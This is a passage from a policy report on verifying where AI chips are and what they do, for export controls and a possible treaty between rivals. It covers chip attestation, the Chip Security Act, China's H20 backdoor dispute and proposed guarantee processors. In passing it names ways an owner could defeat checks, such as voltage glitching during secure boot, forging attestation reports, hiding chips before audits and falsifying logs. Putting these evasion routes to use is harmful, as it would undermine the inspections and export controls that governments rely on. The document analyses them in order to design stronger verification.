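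Most customers have reason to cooperate. A vice president of International Computer Concepts, which sells NVIDIA systems in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval for GPUs. An honest buyer wants to show that its chips are where they should be, and NVIDIA can refuse to sell more to a buyer whose chips are elsewhere. An inspecting state would not have that leverage over a rival that made its own accelerators or already had all the chips it needed.

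A chip's location also doesn't reveal who is using it. A Chinese company can rent GPUs in Malaysia that pass every location check. The US Commerce Department issued a separate rule restricting this in November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, reports that overseas data centers now need a license to supply firms headquartered in China with more than 12 million points of processing performance. If the rule uses the standard export-control measure, in which an H100 scores about 15,800, the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Regulators will have to use customer records, not the chips, to determine whether a data center has exceeded it.

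### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025, would require checks on exported chips. Congress had not passed it by early December 2026, but its chances looked good. On December 3, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other export-control bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. His was the last approval the plan needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

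The Chip Security Act may not require anything of a root of trust, because the Commerce Department could carry it out without collecting signed reports from accelerators. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad, but periodic audits of the buyer's site would count as one. An earlier text, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), also accepts timed replies to a landmark server and certain certifications from American companies that keep secure control of their chips.

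Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, points out that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so a smuggler might have time to bring chips back before the auditors arrive.

The final text could also differ from the March version. In June, Huizenga (2026), the act's House sponsor, drafted an amendment to the House defense bill that would have the government start by assessing which mechanisms could reveal that someone had diverted a chip or accessed it illegally.

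Industry and legislators disagree about whether the technology is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Foster has nothing in writing and that NVIDIA did not respond to questions about the conversation. Within three weeks of that report, NVIDIA was promoting Fleet Intelligence as a way to verify location, which makes Foster's account easier to believe. In this debate, "feasible" means good enough to catch smugglers, and nobody has claimed that the checks would hold against a state with its own chip laboratory.

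Opponents also argue, as in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, that a mandatory location function would give attackers a new way in. Supporters reply that the act rules out the most dangerous functions. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* says the act "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. But the clause it quotes only prevents the act from being read as requiring mechanisms that could hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A chip maker could still add one voluntarily or under another law.

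That gap matters to a foreign buyer because some proposals do combine the two functions. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that the authorities could use reliable location reports to deactivate chips that turn up in a country under export controls.

### China and the H20

China's government has objected to this combination. On July 31, 2025, about two months after legislators introduced the Chip Security Act, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a GPU designed for the Chinese market to stay within American export limits. The regulator cited American calls for tracking functions in exported chips. It also said that American AI experts, whom it did not name, had revealed that NVIDIA's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

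NVIDIA's stated position is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." It denied that its chips have backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely, and argued that a built-in kill switch would help hackers.

Neither side gave evidence that settled the matter. The regulator's announcement did not describe a test of an H20 or identify a suspicious circuit or piece of firmware. A remote shutdown is possible to build, but that does not show that NVIDIA put one in this chip. Outsiders could not verify NVIDIA's denial either, because they cannot read the GPU's firmware. Even a perfect examination of an H20 in July 2025 would not have covered later firmware, which NVIDIA can sign for chips it has already sold.

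Within weeks, Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the H20. In September, they told large technology companies to stop ordering another NVIDIA chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. By December 2026, the United States was still allowing sales of the more powerful H200 to China case by case, but NVIDIA had stopped making it, Faisal reports. It is hard to say how much of this was due to security concerns. China also wants its companies to buy domestic accelerators such as Huawei's Ascend, and a complaint about backdoors was useful in a trade dispute whether or not officials believed it.

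A treaty negotiator would face the same complaint whatever its motive. The H20 case suggests that a rival state will not accept a vendor's word about a security function, at least when it has other reasons to refuse. American legislators described location reporting as protection against smuggling, while a Chinese regulator treated it as grounds for suspicion. Beijing's position has not softened since. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, describes its reaction when the Senate moved to add the three bills to the defense bill.

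The dispute is poor evidence of how China would respond to a function it had helped design. The proposed tracking supported American export controls, applied only to American chips, and offered China nothing in return. Under a treaty, both states would accept checks on their own accelerators. Nobody has yet made that offer publicly, so any prediction of China's response is a guess.

Export policy may also be removing the easiest case for treaty attestation, in which American inspectors check American chips in Chinese data centers. The AI Overwatch Act, now attached to the defense bill, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. China's newest data centers would then have to use domestic accelerators, whose attestation American inspectors have less reason to trust, or smuggled GPUs, whose owners would want to keep them off any register.

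### A confidential evaluation in Britain

Britain has tried something closer to the joint tests that Baker and colleagues propose. The government's AI Security Institute ran a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. The aim was to evaluate a model without giving the institute the model's weights or showing Anthropic the institute's questions.

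The pilot appears to have used NVIDIA H100 hardware in confidential mode, with a small public model instead of a commercial one. On such a system, each side can check the CPU's report on the virtual machine and the GPU's report on its firmware before releasing anything secret.

The pilot is encouraging because two organizations that want to work together can use chips already on the market to limit what each has to reveal. But the model was public, so neither side had much to lose if the protection failed. The pilot therefore tested whether the procedure works, but not whether it can keep a valuable secret.

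The participants were also on good terms. Ansari notes that developers take part in the institute's evaluations by agreement, and a company that distrusted the arrangement could decline. Both sides could accept the chip makers as neutral. A hostile state that owned the model and kept the server in its own building could use an attack like TEE.fail to forge the CPU's report and read the questions.

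A state could also submit a harmless model in place of a dangerous one, which Anthropic had little reason to do. The attestation would still be valid, so inspectors would need separate evidence that the state was using the submitted weights in its data centers.

### Is hardware attestation a legal requirement anywhere?

No international agreement or voluntary accord is publicly known to require signed reports from AI accelerators. According to Ansari, proposals for international control of AI hardware were still conceptual or in early negotiation in April 2026. NVIDIA's requirement that neoclouds use Fleet Intelligence is one company's condition of doing business. The Chip Security Act, if it passes, will require exporters to address chip diversion but may leave attestation optional.

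Domestic rules on AI training have not relied on these security blocks. Ansari found that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on developers to report their own computing. The European Union sets a legal threshold, the United States had a reporting requirement until President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and the United Kingdom asks for voluntary cooperation. None had an independent technical way to check that reported figures were accurate or that developers had disclosed every large training run. These governments have not yet asked their own companies for the kind of evidence that a treaty between rivals would require.

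## What would have to change before these blocks could serve a treaty?

Chip makers could close some gaps in their attestation quickly by publishing files they already have. Others need new firmware, and some need new silicon. The table lists the main changes, who would have to make them, and what an inspecting state could then check.

| Needs | Change | Who has to act | Prerequisite | Claim it would support |
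|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Publish reference values and name the certificate authority for Ascend chips | Huawei | A documented report format | A registered Ascend chip has known firmware |
| Documents | Issue reference files and dated revocation lists for offline use | NVIDIA, Huawei | Root certificates that inspectors already hold | Chips in a disconnected building are genuine and have approved firmware |
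| Documents | Let both states review and rebuild closed firmware | Chip makers and both governments | Secrecy terms and reproducible builds | Reviewers found no hidden function in the approved firmware |
| Firmware | Attest every covered chip at random times, in any mode | Chip makers | Signing code that does not interrupt jobs | Registered chips very likely kept their approved firmware between inspections |
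| Firmware | Sign the routing of links between accelerators | NVIDIA, Huawei | A way to bind one rack's reports together | These accelerators, and no others, could exchange data at full speed |
| Firmware | Log jobs and sign workload certificates | Chip makers | Joint approval of the firmware, and a way to recognize disguised weights | A cluster trained a declared model with declared code and data |
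| Silicon | Add an isolated security module | Chip designers | An open design that both states accept | Records come from a small program that both states have examined |
| Silicon | Add counters that can only increase | Chip designers | An agreed definition of approved firmware | No record is missing and no unapproved firmware ran |
| Silicon | Make the package reveal interference | Chip designers and packaging firms | Tests by laboratories with a state's resources | Nobody opened the chip to copy its key |

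Documents would help most with Ascend, because NVIDIA already publishes most of what inspectors would need to check a report.

Outside review is slower because few people can attack hardware at the level of a state laboratory. Baker and colleagues suggest saving those people for designs that have already been piloted. Intelligence agencies, or entrants in an international contest, would then attack a design before it went into mass production. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, recommends starting sooner, with a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of AI chips already on sale.

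New firmware could reach millions of installed chips. Only the chips' makers can sign it, so joint approval of firmware should come before a job log or at the same time. Coverage of the links between GPUs should also come early, so that inspectors can tell which chips' logs belong together.

New silicon could provide protection that firmware cannot. CNAS sketches a hardened security module that would block an accelerator from operating unless its firmware was valid and up to date. Petrie and Aarne describe a tamper-evident enclosure with a conductive mesh in its walls. The chip would derive its secret key from the mesh's electrical properties, so cutting through the mesh would destroy the key. This design needs no battery, but the key still travels along wires inside the chip when the chip reads it, and an attacker who reached those wires could copy it. The enclosure would also have to let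 out up to 1,200 watts of heat for a Blackwell B200.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes security blocks built from standard circuit components. As Ansari describes it, thousands of these blocks would each disable part of the chip unless regularly authorized. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion. Ansari doubts that such small blocks leave enough room for defenses against physical attacks. The blocks may also do more than a treaty needs, since they stop a chip from working and inspectors may only want evidence of what it did.

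### Could the GSP check treaty rules?

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes enclosing AI accelerators securely with a "guarantee processor", which would check whether a chip's work follows agreed rules. Ideally, engineers would design this combination, called flexHEG, from scratch, but the paper recommends using existing technology wherever possible. It calls for research into whether a firmware update could turn a processor already on an accelerator into a guarantee processor, and for companies to open-source their existing modules, such as NVIDIA's GSP.

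The GSP is an obvious candidate because it can reach the GPU's memory controllers and sits on the same die, where an attacker would struggle to feed it false signals. With new firmware, it might hash the GPU's memory at random moments and record the programs the host sends. Auditors could later ask the operator for the full memory contents, check them against the hashes, and use the code and data to reproduce the steps between two snapshots.

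Petrie and Aarne estimate that a record of the programs would grow by about 10 KB per second on each accelerator, or 26 GB a month. The operator could store it if the GSP kept a running hash that would expose any later change. But for 100,000 accelerators, the combined record would grow by 1 GB per second, so the chips would have to share the work of analyzing it.

Confirming that the GPU did the recorded work is harder. Petrie and Aarne would like a guarantee processor to repeat a sample of the calculations. This processor would have about as much computing power as one of the 192 streaming multiprocessors, the main computing units, on a Blackwell chip. NVIDIA has not published the GSP's spare capacity, but the GSP is a management processor and is unlikely to have nearly that much. The GSP could skip this check, but the inspecting state would then have to trust the GPU's design to ensure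 that the GPU follows its instructions.

A limit on training would also apply to all the chips used to train a model, but each GSP is on only one of them. Petrie and Aarne describe a way to combine counts from many chips. Whenever an accelerator sends data to another, it also sends a list of the chips that contributed and the number of operations each performed. If chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back, a single running total would reach 5,000 because it would count A's operations twice. The list avoids this by recording 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B separately. A list of a million chips would take up about 30 MB. But the method needs a processor that controls all the data entering and leaving the chip, and public documents do not show whether the GSP could do this for NVLink traffic.

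### How would NVIDIA update it?

The host's driver already supplies the GSP's main firmware at each start, so a version that checked treaty rules could arrive as a driver update. Petrie and Aarne note that if the treaty required only evidence, operators could install updates voluntarily. Each report would show which firmware version was running, and inspectors could reject old versions.

If the chip had to enforce the rules itself, an operator could avoid a new rule by not installing the firmware update that adds it. Petrie and Aarne would therefore use offline licensing, in which a chip needs regular approval to keep working, and have each license set the oldest firmware version allowed. With three-month licenses, an operator could delay an update by up to three months. A one-way data link could deliver the licenses to a building with no other outside connection.

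Baker and colleagues suggest a form of licensing that would not let a rival shut down a data center. A small, known group of the inspected state's own chips would issue the licenses. The inspecting state would monitor all communication with that group, so it would know about each license but could not refuse one.

### Objections to reusing the GSP

Because the GSP manages the whole GPU, its firmware would be hard to review. Baker and colleagues interviewed security experts, who often said that chips would be safer with a region that handles only security. For comparison, some open-source hypervisors, which keep virtual machines apart, have only tens of thousands of lines of code. One expert was confident that such a hypervisor could suit high-stakes uses after extensive auditing.

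Secrecy is another obstacle. If NVIDIA showed the GSP's code to a rival's experts, they could look for hidden functions, but also for flaws to exploit. Petrie and Aarne add that auditors may find it harder to confirm that firmware works as intended on a proprietary chip than on a dedicated guarantee processor.

NVIDIA would also remain in control of the firmware. It would have to keep the firmware working across GPU generations, and it could end the arrangement by refusing to sign the next update. The GSP would not help with Ascend chips or TPUs. O'Gara and colleagues list the variety of chip designs and network layouts among the open problems for hardware verification.

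New firmware would also inherit the weaknesses of the chip's secure boot. Petrie and Aarne describe a common attack in which the owner replaces the firmware and disturbs the chip's voltage just as the chip checks the firmware's signature. A chip without defenses against this attack may accept the replacement.

These objections are weaker if the GSP does less. Firmware that signed fresh reports in every mode and kept a simple list of jobs would need less code and computing power than a full guarantee processor. It would still give inspectors more than they have now, but it would not be enough for two rivals who had no other evidence about each other's chips.

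### A separate processor on the network card

For stronger assurance, Petrie and Aarne favor a dedicated processor that outsiders can audit. They think the network card is the most promising place for a group other than the chip maker to add one. The card handles traffic between an accelerator and other servers and already contains programmable processors and encryption circuits. Operators can also replace it without replacing the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne cite Amazon, which was fitting its own network cards to NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks.

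A guarantee processor on the card could observe and encrypt the data passing through it while treating the accelerator as a black box. Its design could therefore work with accelerators from several makers, including Huawei. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the H100's PCIe traffic, at 128 GB/s, would take computation equal to about 0.5% of the GPU's capacity.

The card also cannot observe the data that GPUs in one rack exchange over NVLink, at up to 900 GB/s for each H100, because that traffic does not pass through it. The card could read the GPU's memory directly instead, but those reads pass through other components that a sophisticated owner might alter. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, NVIDIA's confidential mode also blocked other companies' devices from reading the memory this way.

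### How far apart are the experts?

Baker and colleagues consider on-chip checks the most transparent of their six layers of verification, because a chip can examine its own code and data, while outside methods must infer them from power use, network traffic or staff disclosures. But they doubt that the current and next generations of chips are secure enough. Because the accelerator both does the work and checks it, improving its security may slow down or delay the whole product, which chip makers have commercial reasons to resist. Without a major effort, which might include replacing millions of chips, they expect unrepairable design flaws. They still think existing features might prove adequate, or that on-chip checks could be added to a treaty that had started with other methods.

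The flexHEG researchers are more optimistic. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their proposal is feasible, although early versions may have weaker security and support only simple rules. Both groups want small, open security designs, and neither would base a treaty on today's GPUs alone. They differ more over how much to rely on existing chips in the meantime. Petrie and colleagues would use them early, partly because real deployments would expose flaws and build trust.

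Ansari reviewed 20 proposed mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty most needs are the least mature. He classes on-chip metering, cryptographic proof of training and flexHEG as plausible ideas with no working prototype. He rates commercial remote attestation as near-term, but a version that could resist a state as still needing research.

The pattern has exceptions. Ansari also rates physical inspections and power monitoring well suited to a treaty, and both are available now, though power monitoring only in a coarse form. His ratings come from his own reading of published work, not a formal survey of experts. Some of the evidence is also out of date. He names the lack of multi-GPU support as the main limit on confidential computing, but NVIDIA has since extended support to eight GPUs, still far fewer than a large training run uses.

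### How long would it take, and what would it cost?

| Source and date | Estimate | What it covers | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, January 2024 | 18 months to 4 years | Developing adequate hardware security | Leading chip firms do the work and build on existing features |
| Ansari, April 2026, citing CNAS's researchers | About 4 more years | Spreading the new chips widely enough | Development has finished |
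| Petrie and Aarne, April 2025 | 3.7 to 7.9 years | Designing new chips and displacing old ones from frontier AI | Computing power keeps growing at its recent rate |
| Petrie and Aarne, April 2025 | 2 to 4 years | New firmware or added components | Integration proves straightforward |
| Baker and colleagues, 2025 | $120 billion | Replacing 4 million GPUs | Each costs $30,000, like an H100 |

If chip makers began in January 2027, the estimates from CNAS and Ansari would put widespread use between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Ansari worries that this may be too late, because governments can most easily impose new designs while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. He estimates that this concentration could erode by about 2032 in a pessimistic case or 2036 in an optimistic one. The deadline matters less for two states that both want a treaty, since each could give orders to its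 own chip makers, but more factories would still mean more places to inspect.

Petrie and Aarne reach their longer range by adding two periods. They allow one to four years for makers to change all the leading designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before the previous generation is no longer useful for frontier development. They cite a finding by the research group Epoch AI that the installed computing power of NVIDIA chips was doubling every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had the new design, the share of computing power in older chips after t months would be:

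2^(−t/10)

Old chips would hold about 11% of total computing power after 2.7 years and 4% after 3.9 years. Their share would be larger if total computing power grew more slowly. A state could keep some of these chips for prohibited work.

The $120 billion estimate is now too low for a worldwide replacement. It covers 4 million GPUs, roughly the number NVIDIA alone shipped in 2023. *How to Catch a GPU*, published in 2026, cites Epoch AI data that put the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Replacing them at $30,000 each would cost $606 billion, though this is only a rough figure because the chips' prices vary widely. A treaty might also cover only the largest clusters. Replacing the chips in one cluster of 10,000 would cost $300 million. Replacing chips at the end of their useful lives would cost much less than replacing them early.

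Research would be cheap by comparison. Petrie and Aarne think a group outside the chip companies could develop a working flexHEG for $10–100 million. Their estimates for the separate projects add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, and possibly more:

- A tamper-evident enclosure would take 2–10 person-years.
- Assessing existing network cards and designing an open guarantee processor would take 12–44.
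- Software to record what a cluster computes would take about 24.
- Automatic checks of those records would take at least 14.

Known funding has been at the bottom of that range. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants for flexHEG research in 2024 and an expected $2–10 million, announced in 2025, for a broader set of hardware mechanisms. Petrie and Aarne wanted a system ready for large-scale use by 2027. There is a flexHEG prototype that measures power use, but Ansari noted in April 2026 that nobody had built the full design or tested it against physical attacks.

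AI systems have become much better at writing and checking code since most of these estimates were published, which should shorten the software projects. They are less likely to shorten manufacturing or the years before old chips go out of use.

### What could today's chips do in the meantime?

Current chips could help inspectors maintain a register by answering nonces that a device in the building sends at random times. Inspectors could then focus on checking in person any chips that did not respond. Blackwell GPUs can already answer these nonces in ordinary mode. For Hopper and Ascend chips, inspectors would have to rely on serial numbers, seals and cameras until new firmware or documents were available.

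Petrie and Aarne see a similar temporary role for software that uses confidential computing to record jobs. They suggest combining it with tamper evidence, outside sensors and the work of intelligence agencies, because the software alone probably could not withstand an attack by a sophisticated owner. For example, if the signed records showed a cluster idle for a week while electricity meters showed it at full power, inspectors would have grounds to demand an explanation. To avoid that, a cheating state would have to falsify the records and the meter readings consistently.

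*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a gateway that could add a record of the data entering and leaving the building. The gateway would still need to be built, but it would not depend on the accelerators' security processors, so a stolen chip key would not compromise it.

Interviews and whistleblower programs need less preparation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to its Gemini models, according to Baker and colleagues. Many people on such projects could notice a large violation. This source of evidence may weaken as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

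Petrie and colleagues would use the same period to build trust in the existing chips. Each state would share design documents and source code, and experts from the other side would question every suspicious choice. Inspectors would take some components apart to check them against the documents. Any flaws they found would go on a list of fixes for the next generation.

Some uncertainty would remain. *How to Catch a GPU* describes a regime in which operators would have to switch off any hardware whose use inspectors could not verify, and inspectors would keep checking that it stayed off. They could do this with electricity meters and cameras, without a signed report from the chip, though the shutdown would be expensive for the inspected state.
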